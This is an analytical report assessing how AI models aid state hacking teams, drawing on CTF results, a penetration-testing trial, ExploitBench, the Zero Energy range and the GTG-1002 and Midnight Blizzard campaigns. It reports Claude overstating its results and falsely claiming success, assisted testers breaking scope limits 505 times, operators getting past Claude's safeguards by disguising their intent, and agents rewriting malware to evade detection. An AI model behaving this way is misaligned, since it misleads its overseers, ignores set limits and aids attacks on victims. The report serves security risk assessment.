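AI made the biggest difference to solve rates where the people were weakest, which suggests that it replaces expertise, but its effect on speed suggests that it multiplies expertise. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that elite AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster than elite human-only teams, while lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable people without AI. The slower teams often got stuck in unproductive loops, which Hack The Box attributed to poor oversight and inexperience with the tools.

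The solve-rate ratio fell partly because a solve rate can't exceed 100 per cent. If 60 per cent of the top human-only teams solve a challenge, the ratio can't exceed 1.67, even if every AI-assisted team solves it. The ratio was highest for medium-difficulty challenges (3.89) and lower for both very easy ones (2.4) and hard ones (2.97), so AI did not simply help more as tasks got easier.

A more serious problem with the speed figures is that a team's rank depends on its agent as well as its people, so an elite AI-assisted team needn't contain elite hackers. The competitor who calls himself 0ca came fifth in the AI contest with an autonomous agent. He writes in *Neurogrid CTF* (2025) that he solved nothing by hand and only started the agent, watched for it to stop and encouraged it to try again. If Hack The Box took the top 5 per cent of each group separately, the elite AI-assisted group had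 six teams, including his. His team's speed would then be evidence that a good agent is fast, but almost no evidence of what AI does for a skilled person.

Teams also chose which side to enter. Hack The Box offered the top three AI teams $50,000 in AI credits, which would attract people who build hacking agents and are probably more committed than the average contestant. More than half of the 958 human-only teams attempted a challenge but completed none, compared with a little over a quarter of the AI-assisted teams. Some of the 3.2-fold advantage must therefore come from differences between the teams that entered each side. When Hack The Box compared only teams that had completed at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27 per cent with AI and 16 per cent without, a ratio of about 1.7.

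Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the interpretation, because it sells cybersecurity training and wrote the report for heads of security who might buy that training. The report concludes that companies need to train people to direct and check AI, and describes skilled staff as the "last line of differentiation". The counts of solved challenges are probably reliable, since the platform recorded them automatically, but the claim that human skill made the elite teams fast helps to sell training and has the weakest support.

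A later event had similar problems. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that AI agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams at Hack The Box's 2026 skills contest, which suggests that strong teams find them useful. Agents held 2.7 per cent of the accounts and earned 4.6 per cent of the points. Fifteen teams completed every challenge, up from three the year before, but the organisers had changed the challenges and could not say how much of the improvement came from AI.

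### Professional testers with a DeepSeek model

In November 2026, researchers in China published the experiment closest to the state team's situation. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, in which companies pay hackers to break into their systems and report what they find. They paired people with similar experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to have access to AI, in this case Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same company network, starting with one address and no information about what lay behind it.

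This test was more open-ended than a contest with set answers. From outside, the testers could reach only the outer zone of the network, and they had to find a way from there into the office, operations and core networks. The researchers also let the same AI agent attack the network once by itself.

| | Mean score | Mean number of flaws found | Reached the internal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 26.75 | 5.6 | 3 of 20 |
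| People with AI | 65.95 | 15.3 | 13 of 20 |
| Agent alone (one run) | 76 | 22 | 0 of 1 |

The agent alone scored higher than the average person with AI but never got past the outer zone. People with AI got inside far more often than people without it. Yu and colleagues conclude that the combination achieved what neither could easily do alone, which would mean that human skill and AI multiply each other's effect. But the comparison with the agent is weak, because an agent with the same 65 per cent chance of getting inside as the assisted testers would still fail in about one run out of three.

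The recordings are better evidence because they show what the people contributed. Several testers helped more by deciding where to spend time than through their technical work. One noticed that the model had stalled on a web application and directed it to a different application, which turned out to be the way in. The agent working alone stayed on the first application and kept finding flaws that didn't give it access. When the model's output said that no options were left, a second tester prompted it to search more broadly, and it got inside. A third tester accepted similar output and stopped.

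The best testers also found things that the model did not. A tester without AI got the highest individual score, 158, while the best score with AI was 135. Two of the three unaided testers who got inside went through the network's gateway. None of the assisted testers managed this, although one told the model to try it. Together, the unaided testers found 16 flaws that no assisted tester reported, 11 of them serious. Twelve of the 13 assisted testers who got inside used the same entry point, so a defender who had run a similar model first might have closed it. An expert who knows other routes would be worth more to a state team than one who only makes the model faster.

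AI also made the testers less careful. The researchers had told everyone which parts of the network were off limits. Testers with AI broke this rule 505 times and those without it eight times, although four people were responsible for most of the 505. A real attacker has no such limits, but every unnecessary scan gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. The test had a filter in front of its web applications but no security staff, so nobody knows how many of the 13 would have reached the internal network unnoticed.

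### Skill and model strength together

Testing the compensation argument requires an experiment that varies both people's skill and the model's strength, as in the invented table, but none of these studies varied both.

| Study | Skill | Model strength | Most skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Compared two tiers | Several leading models, with headline results by tier only | Technical users with some security background |
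| EURECOM | Compared novices and experts | Not compared | Self-described experts |
| Tang and colleagues | Compared by self-reported expertise | Compared only for agents working alone | Three experts among 41 contestants |
| Hack The Box | Compared by final rank | Each team chose its own | Top teams in an open competition |
| Yu and colleagues | Matched between groups | One model | Six testers with extensive experience |

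No people worked with the models in the studies by Sperisen and colleagues and by Doria and colleagues, and Che and colleagues tested only novices. Combining the results doesn't make up for this, because the studies used different tasks. The experts in the reverse-engineering study gained nothing significant from an assistant in 2025, while the testers in China gained a great deal from an agent in 2026. The difference could be because the model was better, because an agent is more useful than an assistant, or because attacking a network leaves more room for human judgement than reading a small program.

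The missing experiment would also need many participants, and experts good enough to stand in for a state team are scarce and expensive. Detecting a difference between two groups' gains takes about four times as many participants as detecting a single gain of the same size, and RAND's 157 participants were too few even to detect a single gain.

Nobody in these studies is known to have been as skilled as elite state hackers. Judging by credentials, the six most experienced testers in the Chinese study come closest, but Yu and colleagues don't report their results separately. The NeuroGrid team that solved every problem may have been better still, but a perfect score doesn't show how hard a problem it could solve. The tests also lasted from a few hours to three days, while an OC5 operation can last for years. In that time, a team could learn how one laboratory works and build tools for it,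 and how useful that knowledge is may depend little on which model the team uses.

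## Where weaker models failed outright: ExploitBench and the Zero Energy range

More tokens, better tooling and expert guidance can all raise a model's success rate, but on some hacking tasks newer models often succeed while older ones never do. If the older model lacks a skill the task requires, running it more times won't make it succeed. Tests in 2026 found gaps like this in writing exploits and in attacking a well-defended network.

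### From a crash to full control

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Google's Chrome browser. All the flaws date from 2024 or later and have since been repaired. The model receives V8's source code, the repair and a short description of the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It has 300 turns to write an exploit that works with V8's normal protections switched on.

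Many earlier tests counted a crash as a success. ExploitBench checks for 16 milestones in five stages:

| Stage | Milestones | What the exploit has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw | 2 | Run the function and the lines that the repair changed |
| Trigger it | 3 | Make the flawed version misbehave or crash when the repaired one doesn't |
| Gain control inside the engine | 4 | Read, write and forge data within V8's sandbox, which is meant to contain the damage |
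| Get out of V8's sandbox | 5 | Read and write memory elsewhere in the program and work out where its parts are |
| Take over | 2 | Redirect the program, then run code of the attacker's choice |

Software checks each milestone, so a model can't pass just by claiming success. For example, it hides a random number in memory and tests whether the exploit can read it back.

Eight publicly available models routinely reached the flawed code and triggered crashes, but under the standard conditions none gained full control. GPT-5.5 came closest, redirecting the program on one WebAssembly flaw. Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, gained full control on 18 of the 41 flaws.

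Lee and Brumley also tested whether help would change this, by giving models targeted feedback partway through and, separately, by running them in their developers' own coding agents. In OpenAI's agent, GPT-5.5 gained full control on the flaw where it had already come closest. That was the only time a public model gained full control in any version of the test. The feedback helped some models and hurt others, and Lee and Brumley concluded that such help mainly saves time and money.

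A state team would have better tooling than a general coding agent, and notes from people who exploit V8 for a living might help more than this feedback did. Still, the help raised the best public model only from none to one, while Mythos Preview managed 18 without its developer's tooling.

### What none out of 41 rules out

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench in their joint assessment of Kimi K3. K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 gained full control with none of the 41 flaws, while the American models did so with an average of 20.

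Epoch AI scores ExploitBench by averaging the share of the 16 milestones that a model reaches on each flaw. If UK AISI and CAISI did the same, K3 reached an average of about five milestones per flaw. The first two stages contain five milestones, so this average is roughly equivalent to triggering the flaw and getting no further.

Failing 41 times doesn't prove that K3's chance of success is zero. If it had the same chance *p* on every flaw, the probability of 41 failures in a row would be

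(1 − p)^41

This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 7 per cent, so that is the highest success rate compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 32 attempts would give a team a 90 per cent chance of exploiting any one flaw. A state could easily afford them and could make them offline on its own copy of V8.

But 7 per cent is a pooled rate, which treats all 41 flaws as equally hard. K3 might instead have a good chance on a few flaws and none on the rest. These three cases all fit the result:

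| K3's chance per attempt | Probability of 0 in 41 | Flaws exploited after 32 attempts at each |
|---|---|---|
| 7% on every flaw | 5% | About 37 |
| 63% on three flaws, zero on the other 38 | 5% | 3 |
| Zero on every flaw | 100% | 0 |

The test therefore can't show whether repeated attempts would get a team through nearly all the flaws, a few of them or none. Lee and Brumley's results suggest that a model's chances vary a lot between flaws. Several public models gained some control inside the engine on WebAssembly flaws, but none did so on flaws in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code while a program runs. The type of flaw made little difference to Mythos Preview's results.

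The milestones would help a team decide where to use its tokens. Another hundred attempts may be worthwhile with a model that sometimes escapes V8's sandbox, but probably not with one that never gets beyond a crash.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The small models in Fort's and Nohl's tests found many of the same flaws as much stronger models, so the gap on ExploitBench looks surprisingly large. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of Mythos Preview helps explain the difference, because it treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

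To assess exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models about equal, partly because they used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older tests.

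Epoch AI could not measure the gain in finding flaws in the same way, because no public test was still hard enough, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations. After Anthropic had given selected companies access to Mythos Preview, the count was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so the increase may have come from more searching.

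Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in this kind of work was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Mythos Preview can often write an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

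A laboratory can repair a flaw without exploiting it, so its model's skill at writing exploits mainly saves its staff from chasing false alarms. A thief has to exploit the flaw, and weaker models lagged most at this in mid-2026. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview's exploit writing a "step-change" and one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted the model.

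### Zero Energy

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a similar gap between models in attacks on a whole network. Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike "The Last Ones", the range has no planted route to the goal.

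*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the defences. The company keeps its office, management and research accounts in three separate systems. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the network's computers. The model starts with standard hacking tools and access to the network but no passwords. It must recover a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password for the research systems, which would give it control of the Windows machines there.

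AISI gave three OpenAI models this goal and no other guidance. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

With 11 successes out of 11, the true success rate could be as low as 76 per cent, which is still far above zero.

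AISI reported that the Astra models worked differently from any model it had watched in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography and detailed knowledge of operating systems and network protocols. This looks more like a new skill than a lower rate of mistakes.

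OpenAI's risk ratings divide models at the same point. A model reaches the top level, "Critical", if it can carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal, or can write zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower. AISI judged that its results supported a Critical rating for the Astra models.

A misconfigured router made the range easier than AISI had intended, because it let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into an outer machine. AISI therefore treats the result as an attack by someone who already has a foothold. That is a reasonable assumption for a state team, which could gain a foothold with a zero-day or through an employee.

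Other simplifications matter more for predicting an attack on a laboratory. AISI switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software also lacked recent security updates, and nobody was watching for intruders.

The Astra models' advantage may be much smaller when somebody is watching. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short challenges:

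| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The newer model was hardly any better at evading detection, so a state team that already knows how to stay hidden would lose little stealth by using the older one. GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests.

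### A missing skill or an unreliable model

Small failure rates compound over a long attack, so a model can fail every run even if it has all the skills it needs. A model with an 85 per cent chance of success at each of 20 steps would complete about 4 per cent of runs, and it would have a 62 per cent chance of failing 12 runs in a row. Those failures would look like a capability threshold, even though the model would need an expert's help at only about three of the 20 steps.

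GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy could be partly of this kind. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caution that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which tested the open-weight model on three sets of tasks, also points to reliability. K3 was strong on limited technical challenges, where it adapted public exploits and built its own tools. On CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, it was the first open-weight model to complete a scenario. GLM-5.2 had often managed the early stages but completed none. On FrontierCyber, a set of open-ended research tasks on real targets, K3 made progress but solved nothing.

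K3's successes on CyScenarioBench came only months after those of the best closed models. At the end of 2025, every model with a published result had scored zero. By June 2026, some models could complete these attacks, but not reliably. According to figures that Epoch AI collected, Opus 4.8 completed 17 per cent of runs, Mythos Preview 29 per cent and Mythos 5 37 per cent.

GLM-5.3 followed the same pattern, completing three of Irregular's 13 scenarios. That count is generous, because a scenario counts as completed if the model succeeds once in many attempts. AsiaOne reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios.

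Irregular concluded from K3's results that the remaining gap had less to do with basic security knowledge than with keeping a long operation coherent, adapting to setbacks and turning partial progress into a result. A state team could help with all three by using scaffolding and having an operator guide the model.

K3's results on ExploitBench and FrontierCyber are harder to explain this way. In both, the model could investigate a flaw but could not turn it into a working attack. Each ExploitBench task involves a single program, so the model has less to keep track of, and a missing skill seems a more likely explanation.

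### How a state team could get past a threshold

In all these tests the models attacked without help from a human expert. An elite team employs people who write exploits, and if the model can only produce a crash, they can turn it into a working exploit. Human experts can exploit the flaws in ExploitBench. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit for each, and Lee and Brumley describe the task as work that professionals do.

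The team may also need only one working exploit, rather than 20 out of 41, and it can let the model produce crashes for all 41 flaws and then choose the most promising. For a single top-priority operation, K3's score of zero would then mean some extra work for the team's experts and little else. That work would add up over many operations. If each exploit took an expert a month, for instance, 20 exploits would take a team of five four months.

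Even a single operation may run out of time. ExploitBench provides the flaw and its patch, which is realistic for an attack on software that the target hasn't updated. If a laboratory installs browser updates within days, the experts have only those days to finish. After that, they need a flaw that nobody has patched. Even a complete V8 exploit leaves the attacker inside the browser's outer sandbox, so the experts would need at least one more flaw to control the computer.

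Experts might have helped the older model on Zero Energy too, since elite hackers' work involves forming hypotheses about unfamiliar systems and building tools to test them. AISI accepts that human steering could improve the agent's results, but it didn't measure by how much. In Yu and colleagues' trial in China, testers helped a stuck model make progress by pointing it at a different application, though the network in that trial had weaker defences.

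A threshold may also last only until the next open-weight release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, about four weeks after K3's release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score, although the two share a base model.

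That score alone doesn't show that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold. It averages about nine milestones per flaw, and a model could reach nine on every flaw without ever escaping V8's sandbox. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai considers the model better at finding and confirming flaws than at deeper exploitation.

Anthropic's tests are stronger evidence. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos. Lee's Firefox exploits also show that the model can complete this kind of work when somebody builds a setup around it. So an open-weight model with this skill was available about six weeks after K3's release.

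noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a new OpenAI model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, so OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months. The model scored 39 per cent on the new version. It may have done better on the original partly because it had seen the older flaws, or exploits for them, during training. The same could apply to GLM-5.3, which Irregular caught reproducing code from memory after it had been told not to. Results on recent flaws are a better guide to how a model would perform against a laboratory that keeps its software up to date.

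Zero Energy may be the next threshold for open-weight models. If they continue to trail by four to seven months, one of them should solve it in the first half of 2027. A state operation that lasts for years can wait that long. The team could break in now with the tools it has, keep its access hidden and return to the protected systems when it has a better model. The laboratory can use those months to find and close the routes that its own model can already detect.

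## A state team with a strong model: the GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Almost all the evidence so far comes from practice systems where no security staff were looking for an intruder. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against live networks. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude to break into organisations, and it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002.

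The group attacked about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

SC Media, a security news site, put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17 per cent, or three to five organisations. That is good enough for general espionage. If a team had a 10 per cent chance of getting into each of the 30 targets, it would have a 96 per cent chance of getting into at least one. But a team that wants one particular laboratory's weights can't settle for an easier target, so its chance would be 10 per cent, or less if the laboratory is better defended than most.

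### What Claude did and what people decided

The group built a framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and Claude divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for flaws or testing a password, and passed them to other copies of itself. The framework tracked each attack, moved it from phase to phase and combined the results. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by disguising the purpose of the work.

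Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | Claude's work | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations and started the campaign |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Reviewed the findings and decided whether to attack |
| Finding and testing flaws | Looked for flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the use of each exploit |
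| Moving through the network | Collected login details and worked out what each one opened | Approved the use of stolen logins, especially on sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Apparently handed access over to other teams |

In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and building an exploit, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and the person's part took 5 to 20 minutes. People accounted for 1 to 14 per cent of the time in both cases. Even if every hour of Claude's work needed 10 minutes of review, one operator could have run about six attacks at once.

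Anthropic estimates in its shorter blog post that people made four to six critical decisions per campaign. They kept the choices that depended most on judgement, including what to attack and what was worth stealing. Some of the testers' most useful contributions in Yu and colleagues' trial were also decisions about where to look next.

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's research on dangerous capabilities, told the House Committee on Homeland Security in December 2025 that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one operator (*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He called this a preliminary estimate, and Anthropic had no comparable campaign without AI to check it against. In RAND's classification, ten experienced professionals are enough for an OC3 operation. An OC5 operation has a thousand people, so the work of ten more would add only 1 per cent to its labour, unless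 many of its members used a similar AI framework at once.

### Cheap parts and skilled assembly

The group mostly used common open-source tools, including network scanners, password crackers, database attack tools and programs for analysing compiled code. Its own software connected these tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to other programs. Claude could then run commands on another machine, control a web browser, analyse code and check whether an exploit had worked.

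The parts were therefore cheap, but somebody had to make them work together reliably. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said this was the hardest part of the system and took the most human work, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Anthropic did not estimate how many people it took or what they cost.

Later cases suggest that attackers didn't need a state's resources to work this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published ten months after the first report, states that every class of attacker the company had investigated now did. PentAGI, a hacking framework that anyone can download, reproduces much of the scaffolding. One espionage group that Anthropic traced to Changsha, China, included two undergraduates. Its AI agents searched for flaws in network equipment around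 the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. So any advantage GTG-1002 had from its tooling probably lasted less than a year.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, matched the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16. Dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk used a similar range, but GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffolding, which let Claude chain the techniques into a complete operation. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a network.

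This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the risk score already includes Anthropic's judgement of how much the model contributed. Guru and colleagues also found that an attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation. This is weak evidence that expertise matters little, because the sample contains only people Anthropic caught, and the most skilled hackers may be the best at avoiding detection.

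GTG-1002 also made little use of the assets that set elite state operators apart. It relied very little on custom malware, and Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. The group may have had no stockpiled zero-days, or may have chosen not to expose them to an American company. Either way, the campaign shows what a competent state team could do with public tools, and an OC5 operation would have far more resources.

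### Invented results and the cost of checking

Claude often overstated what it had achieved. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham testified that it also claimed success when it had failed. The operators had to check everything it reported, which used up some of the time they had saved.

Software can do part of this checking. It can try a password to see whether it works, and GTG-1002's framework confirmed exploits by waiting for the attacked system to contact a server the group controlled. No such test can show whether a document is secret or worth stealing, so a person who knows something about the subject has to read it.

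On a live network, automatic checks also carry a risk. Each time an agent tries an invented password, the login fails, and the target's security staff may notice. An expert who later reviews the results can correct them but can't undo the failed logins. A weaker model that invents more would therefore make a team easier to detect as well as slower. Models probably differ in how much they invent, as Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview suggested.

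### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that help other defenders recognise an attacker. One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, told his followers that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and defenders already had ways to detect them. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "marketing guff" in a BleepingComputer article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's technical questions.

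Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the public. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic's September 2026 report did include indicators, and that security experts largely applauded it.

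SC Media also pointed out that Anthropic had blamed China without explaining how it knew, and that no government had publicly confirmed it. Klein and Graham later said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. They also said that the operators worked from nine to six, took lunch breaks, and stopped at weekends and on a Chinese holiday. These hours are better evidence that the operators were in China than that they worked for the state, so most of the case for state involvement rests on evidence about the infrastructure and targets, which outsiders can't check. Klein said that Anthropic was withholding some of its evidence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation baseless, according to the Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう.

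The most important criticism concerns how much Claude did without help. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had intervened or how reliable the results were. Anthropic based its figure of 80 to 90 per cent on the volume, speed and pattern of requests. A high speed shows that nobody was typing the requests by hand, but an ordinary script can also work faster than a person. Anthropic also got the speed wrong at first, writing "thousands of requests per second" in its blog post and correcting this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

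The percentage also leaves out the work of building the framework. Suppose the campaign would have taken ten people two working weeks, or 100 person-days, and people did 10 to 20 of those days themselves. If five engineers also spent a month building the framework, that would add about 100 person-days, and people would have done 55 to 60 per cent of the total. These figures are invented, but they show how Klein's remark about the human work and Anthropic's headline can both be true. The human share would fall each time the group reused the framework.

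Anthropic had reasons to make the campaign sound impressive. It sells Claude to defenders, and Graham used the case in Congress to argue against relaxing controls on exports of AI chips to China. Still, Anthropic's main technical claim became easier to believe a few months later, when RAND's researchers watched Claude Code complete all their hacking challenges with almost no help. The share of the work that Claude did in September 2025 remains Anthropic's estimate. Publishing indicators would not have let outsiders check it, because they would need the prompts and logs.

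### A leading model under someone else's control

GTG-1002 used one of the strongest models anyone could buy at the time, so it had almost no model disadvantage to make up for. The campaign is evidence that expertise and scaffolding can make a strong model much more effective, but not that they can make up for a weak one. Because there was no comparison group, it is also weaker evidence on the value of expertise than the controlled trials.

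The same framework might have failed with an open-weight model. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were then 6 to 10 months behind closed ones, so the group would have had roughly the abilities of closed models from the previous winter. According to Klein, the hackers Anthropic saw in March 2025 were still copying and pasting from chatbot conversations. Better models explain only part of the change since then. The release of Claude Code also contributed, and an attacker could have connected it to another model.

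It is unclear why a Chinese state group would use an American company's model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected the group to build something in private, and suggested that it wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. Graham said the group needed Claude because it was better than anything available in China.

A later case fits Graham's explanation better. The September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and had no obvious reason to want publicity. When a security product detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the code until the product no longer detected it. The group used Claude even though Anthropic had already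 shown that it watched for such operations.

The Russian group also worked without the best model. Anthropic found that the group was using ordinary Claude models, none of them in the Mythos class, yet it stole mail from at least eight organisations. It got in mainly by phishing, or tricking people into granting access, so a model that was better at writing exploits would have helped it less than it would help a team attacking hardened software. There is no sign that any of the victims used a Mythos-class model for defence, so this case doesn't show what happens when the defender has the stronger model.

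Both groups' choice of model exposed their work to its developer. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also passed technical details to other AI companies. Anthropic could even tell from the logs when the operators took lunch breaks. Groups that run models privately avoid this exposure.

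But two weeks is a long time compared with the attacks. In Anthropic's two examples, breaking in and stealing the data would together have taken Claude three to ten hours. Anthropic also found signs that GTG-1002 had already passed its access to other teams, and banning a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network. A state team could therefore use a closed model for the fast early stages, accept that it will lose the accounts, and continue with its own people or a private model.

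## Hacking groups that run DeepSeek: the Chinese campaigns of 2026

Unlike GTG-1002, which used one of the best models on sale, the attackers in several Chinese operations in 2026 used models from DeepSeek. Those operations are therefore better evidence of how a team manages with a weaker model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by about five months on short hacking tasks and by more than seven on a whole attack.

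### TeamT5's count

Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported the broadest claim in August. According to TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to write malware. TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs that showed hackers using DeepSeek. But the story gives no total, starting date or definition of an attack, and it doesn't explain how TeamT5 counted them.

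If TeamT5 counts an automated scan as an attack, AI could double the number of attacks without causing more break-ins. The starting date of the comparison also matters, because Chinese hacking was already growing. The security firm CrowdStrike recorded a 38 per cent rise in China-linked activity in 2025, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*. At that rate, activity doubles in about 26 months. If TeamT5 was comparing 2026 with 2024, the existing trend could account for most of the increase, although AI may have contributed to that trend.

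Some of the growth has other causes. CrowdStrike (2026) notes that attackers were exploiting newly disclosed flaws faster even before the latest AI models appeared. Chinese groups had also automated their scanning without AI agents. In *Dark models*, Kang Lee (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes QScan, a scanning platform built by a contractor group that operated from 2018 to 2026. The clients of the company behind the group included China's Ministry of State Security and its army. TeamT5 may also have noticed more attacks because it had better access to the hackers' files. A comparison with similar groups that had not adopted AI would help separate these explanations, but TeamT5 has not published one.

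NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a fuller version of the Bloomberg story, describes what three of the groups did:

- Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploits.
- Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains.
- Huapi used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system.

These are parts of real operations, but the story doesn't say what Grimfengxi's exploits broke into or whether Huapi's attack succeeded.

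TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model a group had used, so its count doesn't isolate DeepSeek's effect. The researchers had seen no attacks with the stronger Kimi K3 and thought it cost too much for hackers to run. K3 had been out for less than six weeks, so the lack of attacks may mean little. If cost did keep these groups from using K3, they were spending far less than a top-priority state operation could.

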